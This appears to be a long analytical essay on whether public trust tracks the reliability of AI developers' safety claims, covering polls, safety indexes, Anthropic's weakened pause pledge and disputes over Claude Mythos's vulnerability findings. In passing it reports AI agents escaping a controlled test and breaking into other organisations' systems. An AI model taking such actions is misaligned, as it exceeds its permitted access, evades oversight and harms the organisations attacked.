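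Safety tests mainly inform the estimate of risk. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that it is useful to ask which claims such tests establish. For example, if a model gives no harmful answers to 520 randomly chosen test prompts, a reader can be 95% confident that it would give harmful answers to fewer than about 0.6% of prompts of the same kind. But if people send the model ten million such prompts a year, that limit still allows up to about 57,000 harmful answers, and the test can't establish whether that is too many.

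Suppose a developer estimates that releasing a model would create a 1% chance of a major cyberattack on hospitals over the next year, and everyone agrees on the following amounts.

| | Gain from the release | Loss if the attack happens | Average loss at a 1% chance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $500 million | $1 billion in compensation | $10 million | $490 million gain |
| The hospitals | $50 million | $19 billion after compensation | $190 million | $140 million loss |

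A hospital manager can believe every number in the table and still reject the company's judgement that the risk is acceptable, because her hospital would bear much of the risk and receive little of the benefit. The company could reply that the release produces an average gain of $350 million overall. But whether it is acceptable to endanger some people for a larger total gain is a moral question that better tests of the model would not answer. If the company promised to pay for all the damage, the hospitals would come out $50 million ahead. The manager might then change her mind even though the 1% estimate was the same, at least if she thought money could make up for any harm to patients.

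Patients in Bennett's example can refuse the treatment, but a hospital can't avoid the risk by declining to use the model, since criminals may use it anyway. Because the developer has made the decision for everyone, hospitals have a stronger reason than the patients do to demand that it take their interests into account.

### Values inside the estimate

In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Gürol Irzik and Faik Kurtulmus distinguish basic from enhanced trust in scientists. Basic trust is well placed if scientists honestly report the results of reliable research and the public has good reasons to believe they do. For enhanced trust to be well placed, scientists must also weigh possible errors as the public would when public welfare is at stake, and the public must have reason to believe they do.

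They illustrate the difference with two teaching assistants who supervise exams in separate rooms. Each reports a student for cheating. The professor believes both are honest and competent, but she is especially worried about accusing an innocent student. The first assistant shares her concern, while the second cares more about catching every cheater. The professor has basic trust in both but enhanced trust only in the first, and will be more willing to act on his report.

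A developer faces the same choice between errors when it decides how much evidence it needs before announcing that a safeguard works. If it thinks that relying on a faulty safeguard would be four times as bad as rejecting a sound one, it should announce only if it is more than 80% confident. If the people at risk think it would be 19 times as bad, they would want the developer to be more than 95% confident. A developer that is 90% confident could therefore honestly say that its safeguard works, while the people at risk, looking at the same evidence, would say that nobody has shown this yet.

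The company could avoid much of this problem by publishing the 90% figure and letting others apply their own threshold. But it may also have made value judgements in calculating the figure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses a model with highly uncertain inputs to estimate how much an AI system would help people cause harm. It notes that evaluators can handle this uncertainty with cautious assumptions, but that too much caution risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. How cautious to be depends partly on which mistake would be worse.

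People can disagree about which error is worse without anyone being at fault. Irzik and Kurtulmus discuss the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. They suggest that scientists had more reason than parents to fear wrongly announcing a link, because vaccination rates would fall and put the whole population at risk. A parent who refused the vaccine because she wrongly believed in the link would put her own child at relatively little risk, as long as most other children were vaccinated. They have no data on how either group ranked this error against missing a real link. They conclude that parents could reasonably withhold enhanced trust. But they also conclude that by 2002 parents had good grounds for basic trust in the scientists who found no evidence of a link, because a public report had set out the evidence and its reviewers' credentials and possible conflicts of interest.

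### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

Experts who don't understand the people they advise may also get the facts wrong. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed sheep farmers in the hills of Cumbria, in northern England, about the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Rain deposited radioactive caesium on their land in May 1986. Scientists and political leaders dismissed the effects as negligible, but in June the government banned the sale and movement of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists confidently predicted that the ban would last about three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely, and some 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne published the study in 1992.

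The scientists had relied on observations of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, where plants can still absorb caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. The farmers did not know this chemistry either, but they knew a lot about sheep that the scientists ignored. In one experiment, the scientists fenced sheep in on plots spread with a mineral to see whether it would reduce contamination. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given.

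Officials also advised the farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. One farmer said this would reduce the valley to a desert within days, and others knew it could damage the next year's lambs too. Some farmers followed advice to delay selling and lost their right to compensation as a result. The officials were poor advisers in Bennett's sense because they did not understand what the farmers stood to lose. They had also made factual mistakes about farming that the farmers could have corrected.

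The farmers' distrust spread to other claims. Scientists said that the ratio between two forms (isotopes) of caesium in the fallout showed that it came from Chernobyl, not the nearby Sellafield nuclear site. When Wynne asked farmers why they doubted this, many talked about the secrecy surrounding a reactor fire at Sellafield in 1957. Scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. The farmers had been right to doubt the scientists' certainty, but this did not prove that Sellafield was the main source, as some of them suspected.

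Some farmers thought the scientists had known the truth and hidden it, while others thought the scientists were too arrogant to admit their ignorance. Wynne says that these explanations contradict each other if taken literally, but that both expressed the farmers' sense that outsiders were threatening their way of life. That may explain the distrust, but someone deciding what to believe still needs to know which explanation is right. If the scientists were lying, she should doubt any claim that served their interests, but if they were overconfident, she could still rely on their measurements while doubting their forecasts. Wynne's interviews also cannot show how much trust the officials would have kept by listening to the farmers.

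*The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by Collins and Evans, re-examines Wynne's case as part of a theory that separates expertise from political rights and supports more public involvement in some technical decisions and less in others. The distinction is useful because the farmers had two separate claims to be heard. They knew more than the scientists about sheep, and their stake in the decision would have entitled them to some say even if they had known nothing useful. Hospitals are in a similar position with a model that can find software flaws. To estimate the damage it might do, a developer has to assume how quickly hospitals will repair their systems, and hospital technicians probably know this better than the developer's staff. The hospitals also have a right to object to the risk, however accurate the estimate is.

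### Does this excuse people who deny the facts?

Bennett's argument does not give people an excuse to reject any fact they dislike by saying that the expert doesn't share their values, though critics could object that it does. His sceptics about pandemic policy all accept what scientists tell them about the virus. One thinks that the policy gives too little weight to liberty, another shares the scientists' goals but doubts their strategy, and a third suspects that working from home suits better-paid people more than it suits her own community. Someone might similarly accept all of Anthropic's warnings about AI, agree that preventing a catastrophe matters most, and still think that building the technology is a bad way to prevent one.

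On this view, speakers should state their estimate of the risk separately from their judgement that it is acceptable, and justify each to the people who bear the risk. Separating the two makes it harder to excuse denying the estimate. If a developer says only that a model is safe, a critic can reject the whole claim without saying what is wrong with it. If the developer instead says that there is a 1% chance of an attack and that the benefits justify it, a critic who dislikes that judgement has not given a reason to doubt the estimate.

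A conflict of interest can still be a reason to doubt the estimate. An independent audit can largely remove that doubt, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about acceptable risk.

Surveys often mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. In an essay published by The Manila Times (2026), Ngaire Woods of Oxford University compares AI with vaccines and genetically modified food. She argues that trust in a technology depends partly on whether people think it benefits society and is managed responsibly, and that many people fear powerful groups will take most of AI's benefits. She notes that by 2014 only 37% of Americans believed genetically modified food was safe, compared with roughly 88% of scientists in one survey. But "safe" is ambiguous. Some Americans may have disbelieved the scientists' estimates. Others may have thought that even a tiny risk was not worth taking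 for a product they did not need, and only this group could defend their answer by appealing to their values.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

The usual signs of a good expert are less useful for judging recommendations. Bennett reviews Anderson's criteria and finds that honesty and a willingness to answer critics still matter. Credentials are much weaker evidence, because a person can know a lot about a disease but little about what patients care about. Agreement among experts can even increase suspicion if they all come from the same privileged background. If researchers at every leading AI company agreed that a release was worth the risk, their agreement might show only that people who choose to build AI value it highly.

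More openness would help only up to a point. A developer could publish all its reasoning, including its values, and readers might learn only that it did not have their interests in mind. Bennett prefers spokespeople whom the audience already sees as sharing its values, but only when the advice really is in the audience's interest, since a dishonest spokesperson could mislead people the same way.

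Experts could also build the public's interests into the way they reach their recommendations. Bennett says that people could then be confident in the advice without having to examine the values behind it, but that an emergency may leave no time for long public deliberation. Irzik and Kurtulmus suggest forums in which scientists and a representative group of citizens spend days or weeks discussing an issue, including which errors the citizens most want to avoid. But they concede that enhanced trust is hard to maintain when members of the public disagree about the risks. People who lose the argument may accept the result if they think the process was fair, but they will not have been persuaded that the risk is worth taking.

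At present, developers make most of these judgements themselves. The European Commission describes the European Union's code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. CSET considers the code's safety chapter far more demanding than current industry practice. Yet under the commitment that *AI Act Documents* reproduces, developers specify their own criteria for accepting risk, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, and then choose whether to proceed.

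Developers don't always say what their criteria are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company for promising to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level without defining that level. It argues that the company must already be using some limit, and should state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and an amount of harm. A hospital manager who read that the company would accept a 1% annual chance of a $20 billion attack could argue for a lower limit without disputing any of the company's test results.

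## Do the signs people use track developers' reliability?

People who judge AI developers by their reputation, motives or record assume that these signs indicate how accurate a developer's claims are. Testing that assumption requires measuring how much people believe each developer and how often its claims turn out to be true. Pollsters measured belief many times in 2026. Accuracy is much harder to measure, and the best studies so far measure something close to it, such as whether a company has published evidence that it kept a promise.

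### What the public and the experts believe

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 2026, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The poll had a margin of error of 3 points. Respondents also said, by 55% to 13%, that slowing down AI development would be a good thing.

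Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) repeated a question from August 2024 about how much confidence adults had in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Of the 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026, only 8% said "a great deal" or "quite a bit", 25% said "some", and 59% said "not too much" or "none". The figures in August 2024 were 8%, 24% and 59%. Confidence hardly changed in those 18 months, although the companies released much more powerful models and rewrote several of their safety policies. Good and bad news may have cancelled out, or most people may not follow what the companies do. The share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI did rise, from 62% to 67%, so people were not simply giving the same answers to everything.

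Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27, 2026, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% had not so much trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies. That is 15 points more distrust than Pew found in February, but the gap may not show a rise, because Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac asked about their leaders, whom people may trust less. Opinion was steady on a question whose wording was closer in the two polls being compared. Pew found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64% for an AP-NORC poll in October.

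In a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in May 2026, large majorities thought that AI companies were encouraging people to use AI to gain power and to replace human workers. Smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine or make everyday tasks easier. *Will AI harm humans?* describes another CBS News poll, from September, in which people tended not to expect AI companies to manage the technology responsibly by themselves. Opinion in Britain seems similar. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the big AI companies.

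AI experts are nearly as doubtful as the public. In the second half of 2024, Pew put its question about companies to 1,013 experts who had recently written for or spoken at AI conferences. It found that 55% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public at about the same time. Experts at private companies were less sceptical than those at universities. Those at companies know most about how companies work but also have the most reason to defend them, and the survey can't show which explains their greater confidence.

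Polls like these measure how credible people find the companies, but not whether that judgment is accurate, because nobody knows what percentage of people ought to trust AI companies. If the companies are careless, 59% distrust may be too low. General questions also don't measure how well people discern which claims to trust. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), put to Americans in November, asks for a single rating of all the major companies' leaders. Someone who believes what the leaders say about dangers but not what they promise has to average the two.

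People can distrust the companies and still believe some of what they say. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a danger that the heads of AI companies have warned about. Since 74% had little or no trust in those leaders, at least 47% must have both distrusted them and shared the concern. Their concern may have come from something else, such as news of the summer's break-ins. Even so, it would have been wrong to predict from their distrust alone that they would dismiss the warning.

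Answers about trust may also partly reflect people's politics. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a 2023 American survey and found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. Trust may make regulation seem unnecessary, but it is equally possible that people who oppose regulation of any industry tell pollsters they trust the companies, in which case their answers contain little information about AI developers.

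### Three things people look for in an expert

Psychologists can measure trust in more detail than most pollsters do. In 2015 Friederike Hendriks, Dorothe Kienhues and Rainer Bromme published the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a questionnaire about how much laypeople trust an expert they find online. Respondents rate the expert on 14 scales between pairs of opposites. Six scales, such as competent to incompetent, measure expertise. Four, such as honest to dishonest, measure integrity, and four, such as considerate to inconsiderate, measure benevolence, or good intentions towards others. The researchers confirmed in samples of 237 and 345 people that answers within each group of scales rose and fell together. In an experiment with 137 others, ratings of all three qualities changed when the researchers varied what people knew about the expert.

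Of the three ratings, expertise matters most for a claim that a model cannot scheme, integrity for an incident report, and benevolence for promises and for advice that a risk is acceptable. Pew's word "responsibly" could cover all three, so its 59% may include people who think the companies are dishonest and people who think they are sincere but lack expertise. The CBS News question about motives comes closest to measuring benevolence alone, and many people evidently see the companies' intentions as mixed.

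People who use AI tools seem to judge them mainly by whether they work. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, studied 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI, written between November 2022 and June 2025. They paid people to label a sample of posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither, then used AI models to label the rest. Trust was slightly more common than distrust. Competence, reliability and familiarity came up most often, and the most common reason for both trust and distrust was the writer's own experience with the tools. The labels are fairly rough, since the people labelling the sample agreed only moderately well, and people who post about AI on Reddit are not typical of the public.

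Personal experience with a chatbot is good evidence about whether it can summarise a report, but nearly worthless as evidence for many safety claims. The chatbot would answer ordinary questions just as well if criminals could steal its weights, or if its developer had skipped testing whether it could help someone make biological weapons, so the likelihood ratio of a good answer is close to 1.

### How doctors treat company-funded research

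The best experiment on how experts react to a speaker's financial interest comes from medicine. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues had 269 American physicians read short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was (high, medium or low) and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, or gave no funding source. The physicians then rated the trials and said how willing they would be to prescribe the drugs.

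The odds that physicians were willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a highly rigorous trial as after a medium one (odds ratio 3.07), and about a third lower after a poor trial than after a medium one (0.64). Naming a drug company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, lowered their rating of the trial's rigour (0.63), their confidence in its results (0.71) and their willingness to prescribe (0.68). Compared with NIH funding, company funding roughly halved the odds that they were willing to prescribe (0.52). For example, if 50% of physicians would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would do so after the same trial with company funding.

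The physicians trusted company-funded trials less, by about the same amount whether the trial was good or bad. That would be correct if company-funded trials of every quality were less reliable than they looked, perhaps because companies hide their unfavourable trials. The cancer drug study that Goldman cited gives some reason to suspect this. But the physicians also wrongly rated the trial itself as less rigorous when a company had funded it, although the summary described the same methods whoever had paid.

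Rigour still affected the physicians' prescribing more than funding did. If the two effects multiply, the odds of prescribing after a highly rigorous company trial were about 1.6 times the odds after a medium-quality NIH trial (3.07 × 0.52). The physicians could judge rigour because they had medical training and the summaries described the methods. A newspaper reader who hears that an AI company has tested its own model usually has neither relevant training nor a description of the methods. She may have to rely on the company's motive alone, which does not distinguish one developer from another.

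### When confidence backfires

People find confident speakers more believable, at least at first. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), by the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments in which people read testimony and judged the witnesses. An error hurt a witness's credibility more if she had been confident about the mistaken detail than if she had admitted she was unsure of it. After an error, the less confident witness could seem more credible than the confident one. The participants apparently considered whether a witness knew which parts of her own testimony were reliable.

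This finding gives some hope that people will learn to trust careful developers. If someone breaks a safeguard, a company that said it was 70% sure of it should lose less credibility than one that called it unbreakable. However, the researchers made sure participants learned about the error. The public hears about few of the mistakes in AI companies' safety claims, and people who never hear about them will go on preferring the confident company.

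*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, a later paper by Tenney and colleagues (2019), found another way that people can benefit from overconfidence. Participants judged possible advisers or collaborators who expressed confidence either in words or through their manner, and then learned how well these people had performed. Overconfident people made a better first impression in both cases. After learning the results, participants judged those who had expressed confidence in words less favorably than cautious people, but still preferred those who had expressed it through their manner. That preference disappeared only when the confidence was clearly tied to a claim that could be shown to be false.

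An AI company can also look confident without saying anything false, for instance by holding a polished launch event or publishing a very long safety report. If its safeguards later fail, critics have no false statement to cite, whereas they could disprove a verifiable claim of the kind Brundage and colleagues recommended. The experiments suggest that audiences punish a company more severely after a failure if it made a verifiable claim, even though the claim gave them better information. The experiments studied individuals, not companies, so the effect might be weaker where journalists keep lists of what a firm has said.

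### Experiments with AI

Recent experiments with AI have mostly studied trust in the technology rather than in the companies that make it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) showed people comments, some of which contained faulty reasoning, with labels that attributed them to a human, an AI or both. A control group saw no label. The label alone changed how much people trusted a comment. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified their label, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled human, 2.88 for those labelled AI and 2.71 for those without a label.

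It is less clear whether the labels made people worse at spotting bad arguments. Participants who saw no label gave slightly lower confidence ratings to faulty comments than to sound ones (3.79 against 3.90), while no labelled group showed a significant drop. The labels may have distracted people from the reasoning, but the difference between the groups was not itself statistically significant, so chance could explain it.

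*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) randomly assigned people to either a generic disclaimer or one of four fuller descriptions of the risks of asking an AI about health. The descriptions were either general or specific to health, and some explained how the risks arise. The researchers predicted that fuller warnings would lower people's trust in the AI and make them more confident about when to rely on it. Even if both predictions hold, people can feel more confident in their decisions without making better ones.

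None of these experiments varied what an AI company says about its own model, what it stands to gain or who has reviewed its claim. Kesselheim's experiment with physicians and Tenney's with witnesses suggest how people might react to an AI developer, but a developer is a more confusing source than those in either experiment because its warnings and reassurances can both serve its interests.

### Have developers done what they promised?

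In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Apple signed the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* breaks these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, with an average of 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, took the top six places with at least 60% each.

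Membership of the Forum would therefore have been a useful sign. If the six members scored at least 60% and OpenAI scored 83%, the other ten companies averaged at most about 47%. An outsider who knew only which of two signatories belonged to the Forum would always have been right to guess that the member had documented more of its commitments.

But the study credits a company only if the company itself has published enough evidence. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security but withheld the details to avoid helping thieves, and apart from a commitment on public reporting, they had never promised to disclose what they did. If 80% of companies protected their weights properly and a third of those published the details, 73% of companies would score zero, and nearly three-quarters of those would have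 kept their promise. A low score on weights is therefore weak evidence of a broken promise, though it does show that outsiders had no way to check.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and how openly they share information. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technology, collected public documents and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the Institute averaged them. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

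The index measures safety practice, which is only part of what makes a company's claims believable. The Institute says that it can't verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume they are telling the truth. Using the grades to judge a company's honesty is therefore circular, at least where the evidence came from the company. The Institute also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't publish its practices, so the index shares the main weakness of the White House study. Companies may rank highly in both just because they publish the most.

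The experts also decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's lead over OpenAI (2.66 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3) is larger than the disagreement among the graders. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the Institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, against developing superintelligence. A careful and honest developer could reasonably decline to do either.

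The index is also a snapshot. It ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly because of its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers, though the grade was only a C+. In July, a month after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. One incident doesn't refute the ranking, but good marks for testing reflect how a company looks for dangers, and a company can look harder than its competitors and still miss one.

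The Institute concludes that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI make reassuring public statements that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. It also concludes that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most closely watched of these commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, it promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for the models it was building. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

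Anthropic published its new policy instead of secretly breaking the old one, so people knew to stop relying on it. Pausing alone would also arguably have done little good if less careful competitors had carried on. But a pledge to pause is most valuable when competitors are close behind, because that is when a company will most want to continue. A promise that lapses then gives outsiders much less protection than the original did. Anyone who relied on the original in 2023 had that protection for less than two and a half years.

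The change is a hard test for the signs that outsiders use. Someone who in 2023 had to guess which developer would keep a promise to pause would probably have chosen Anthropic, which talked about the dangers more than most and had written its promise into a detailed public policy. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, so the signs didn't distinguish between the companies on this question. All four faced the same competition, so these aren't four independent failures, but they suggest that a company's circumstances predict how long such a promise will last better than its character does.

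A public promise is also a costly signal only if breaking it harms the company, and Anthropic seems to have suffered little. The graders complained of shifting standards and said that such retreats had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet they still gave Anthropic's framework the best grade, a B-. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the early months of 2026. Customers may never have cared about the pledge, or they may have been reassured that their supplier would not suddenly stop work. Either way, the next company to make such a promise can expect a small penalty for withdrawing it, so outsiders should treat the promise as weaker evidence than they would have in 2023.

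Anthropic's record on other commitments is better. The Institute notes that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Unlike a promise about the future, the refusal had an immediate cost. In the same report, the Institute criticises the company's other military work. An outsider could defend quite different opinions of Anthropic depending on which of these episodes she had heard about, so a single rating of its trustworthiness means little.

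### Public trust and company records compared

If people's trust followed companies' records, companies with better records would be trusted more. Two polls give figures for particular firms or their leaders. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a release from a public affairs consultancy, reports a survey of 1,566 registered voters in May 2026. CNBC and the research firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine leading figures to deal responsibly with AI. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk gives the results in *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026).

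The table covers the eight companies in the survey of voters. A net rating is the percentage with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

| Company | Voters' view of the company | Voters' net rating of its chief executive | Young adults who distrust its chief executive | White House commitments score | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
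| Anthropic | Unfavourable | −33 | About 75% | 60% or more | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | Unfavourable | −51 | About 70% | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google | Favourable | – | About 75% | 60% or more | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | Unfavourable | −66 | About 70% | 60% or more | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | Unfavourable | – | About 70% | Did not sign | 0.65 (F) |
| Microsoft | Favourable | −3 | 65% | 60% or more | Not graded |
| Amazon | Favourable | – | – | 60% or more | Not graded |
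| Apple | Favourable | – | – | 13% | Not graded |

Voters' general opinion of a company has no obvious connection with its record on AI. They liked Apple, which had the lowest score of all 16 signatories, and disliked OpenAI, which had the highest. The comparison is a little unfair to Apple, which signed in July 2024 and had only five months to publish anything before the study stopped collecting evidence. Voters were probably also thinking of Apple's phones, since most of what they know about the company has nothing to do with AI.

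Voters did not simply carry those opinions over to AI. For online search, 54% chose Google, but only 10% trusted it most to develop AI responsibly. That was the highest share for any of the eight companies, and 59% chose none of them or were unsure. People seem to understand that a firm can be good at one thing and unproven at another. But few of those who withheld general trust from all the companies distinguished one developer from another.

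The two polls gave opposite results for the executives. Among voters, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had a better net rating than Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had a better one than Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The index ranks their companies in the same order, but with only three companies, the two orders would match by chance one time in six. Amodei may also have been less unpopular because he was less well known, since people who have never heard of an executive pull his net rating towards zero. Pew found that 44% of Americans used ChatGPT but only 6% used Anthropic's Claude.

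Among the young adults, distrust was slightly higher for the companies with better grades. Across the five companies with both figures, the correlation between distrust and the index score is about 0.6, whereas it would be negative if people distrusted the lower-scoring companies more. This isn't good evidence that young people tend to distrust the more reliable companies. With five companies, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual test, and the distrust figures are rounded and differ by only 5 points. A few more points of distrust for Elon Musk would have changed the result considerably.

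The comparison can show that trust does not follow the companies' records closely enough for a pattern to be obvious in a table, but it can't rule out a connection, let alone identify which signs people used. Opinions of Musk and Zuckerberg surely depend a lot on politics and social media. Neither record measures how often a company's safety claims proved true, so even a perfect match would have shown only that people trust the companies with the best-documented safety practices.

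Because so few firms build the most advanced models, researchers could study individual claims instead of comparing companies. These firms make hundreds of specific statements a year about release dates, test results and incidents, and many eventually prove true or false. People could estimate the probability that each statement in a sample is true before the outcome is known. Researchers could then calculate a Brier score, which measures the accuracy of such estimates, for each audience and see whether the signs it relied on helped it judge the claims accurately.

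## Are well-founded safety claims being rejected?

Until researchers score a large sample of developers' claims, the best way to see whether people reject well-founded ones is to look at individual cases. These need to be chosen carefully, because a claim can turn out to be true even if there wasn't good reason to believe it when it was made. A commentator who predicts a stock market crash every January will eventually be right, but it was still reasonable to ignore her.

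A safety claim counts as well founded but wrongly rejected only if the developer had good support for it at the time, the audience could see that support (or good signs of it, such as a competent outside check), and many people rejected it anyway. Rejecting a claim means calling it false or dismissing it as marketing. Someone who says that a company hasn't yet shown something is only suspending judgement, as Anderson advises laypeople to do when experts haven't agreed.

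The dispute over Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best-documented case of 2026. Anthropic claimed that the model finds serious flaws in major software, that it is far better at this than its predecessors, and that withholding it from the public was necessary. The evidence for each claim is very different, so a single verdict on the announcement would be misleading.

### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme in which eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software before other companies built models with similar abilities. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

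Anthropic said that Mythos was much better than earlier models both at finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, and at developing exploits, which are working attacks built on those flaws.

Outsiders could check very little of this at first. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explained in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, that programmers had so far fixed less than 1% of the vulnerabilities, so publishing details of the rest would help criminals. They described a few that had been fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For some of the others they published a hash, a short digital fingerprint of a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the hash, which will prove that Anthropic had it in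 April. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the flaw is serious. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that some of their claims were hard to verify.

Two weeks later, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) described a continuing debate over whether Mythos had started an era of AI-aided hacking or was a fairly normal advance that Anthropic was hyping.

### Does Mythos find serious flaws in major software?

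The first substantial evidence from outside Anthropic came on April 21, when Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that version 150 of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos had identified. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so it was not disinterested. But a company gains little by inventing vulnerabilities in its own product, and Mozilla's engineers had to spend time fixing each one.

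In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the number extraordinary. One of his readers objected that the release notes credited only three bugs to Claude and rated just one of them "high". The two counts may not conflict, because software makers can fix a vulnerability without giving it a separate public notice. Still, someone with only the announcement and the release notes could not tell how many of the 271 were serious.

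Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on May 22, gave much larger numbers. The project's partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two grades. Anthropic had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and had found 6,202 high or critical vulnerabilities by the model's estimate. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these.

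Software maintainers are harder to convince. One is Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with over 20 billion installations. His *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* describes his team's assessment of a Mythos report they received in May. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) examined the public ledger in which Anthropic lists the vulnerabilities it has disclosed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reported on a bigger batch of findings from another Anthropic service, which may or may not use Mythos.

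| When | Who judged the findings | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Contractors hired by Anthropic | 198 reports | 89% got exactly the severity grade that Claude had given |
| May | Six security firms, and Anthropic in a few cases | 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical | 90.6% were real; 62.4% were high or critical |
| May | curl's maintainers | 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities | 1 vulnerability, of low severity |
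| September | Maintainers of many projects, as compiled by Garrity | Ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had graded | Claude rated 91.5% high or critical; maintainers rated 51.3% so |
| November | curl's maintainers | 45 reported vulnerabilities | 5 vulnerabilities, all of low severity |

Claude's severity grades look worse when maintainers judge them than when Anthropic's contractors do. The maintainers know best whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, but they may also prefer to see their own mistakes as minor. Stenberg says curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

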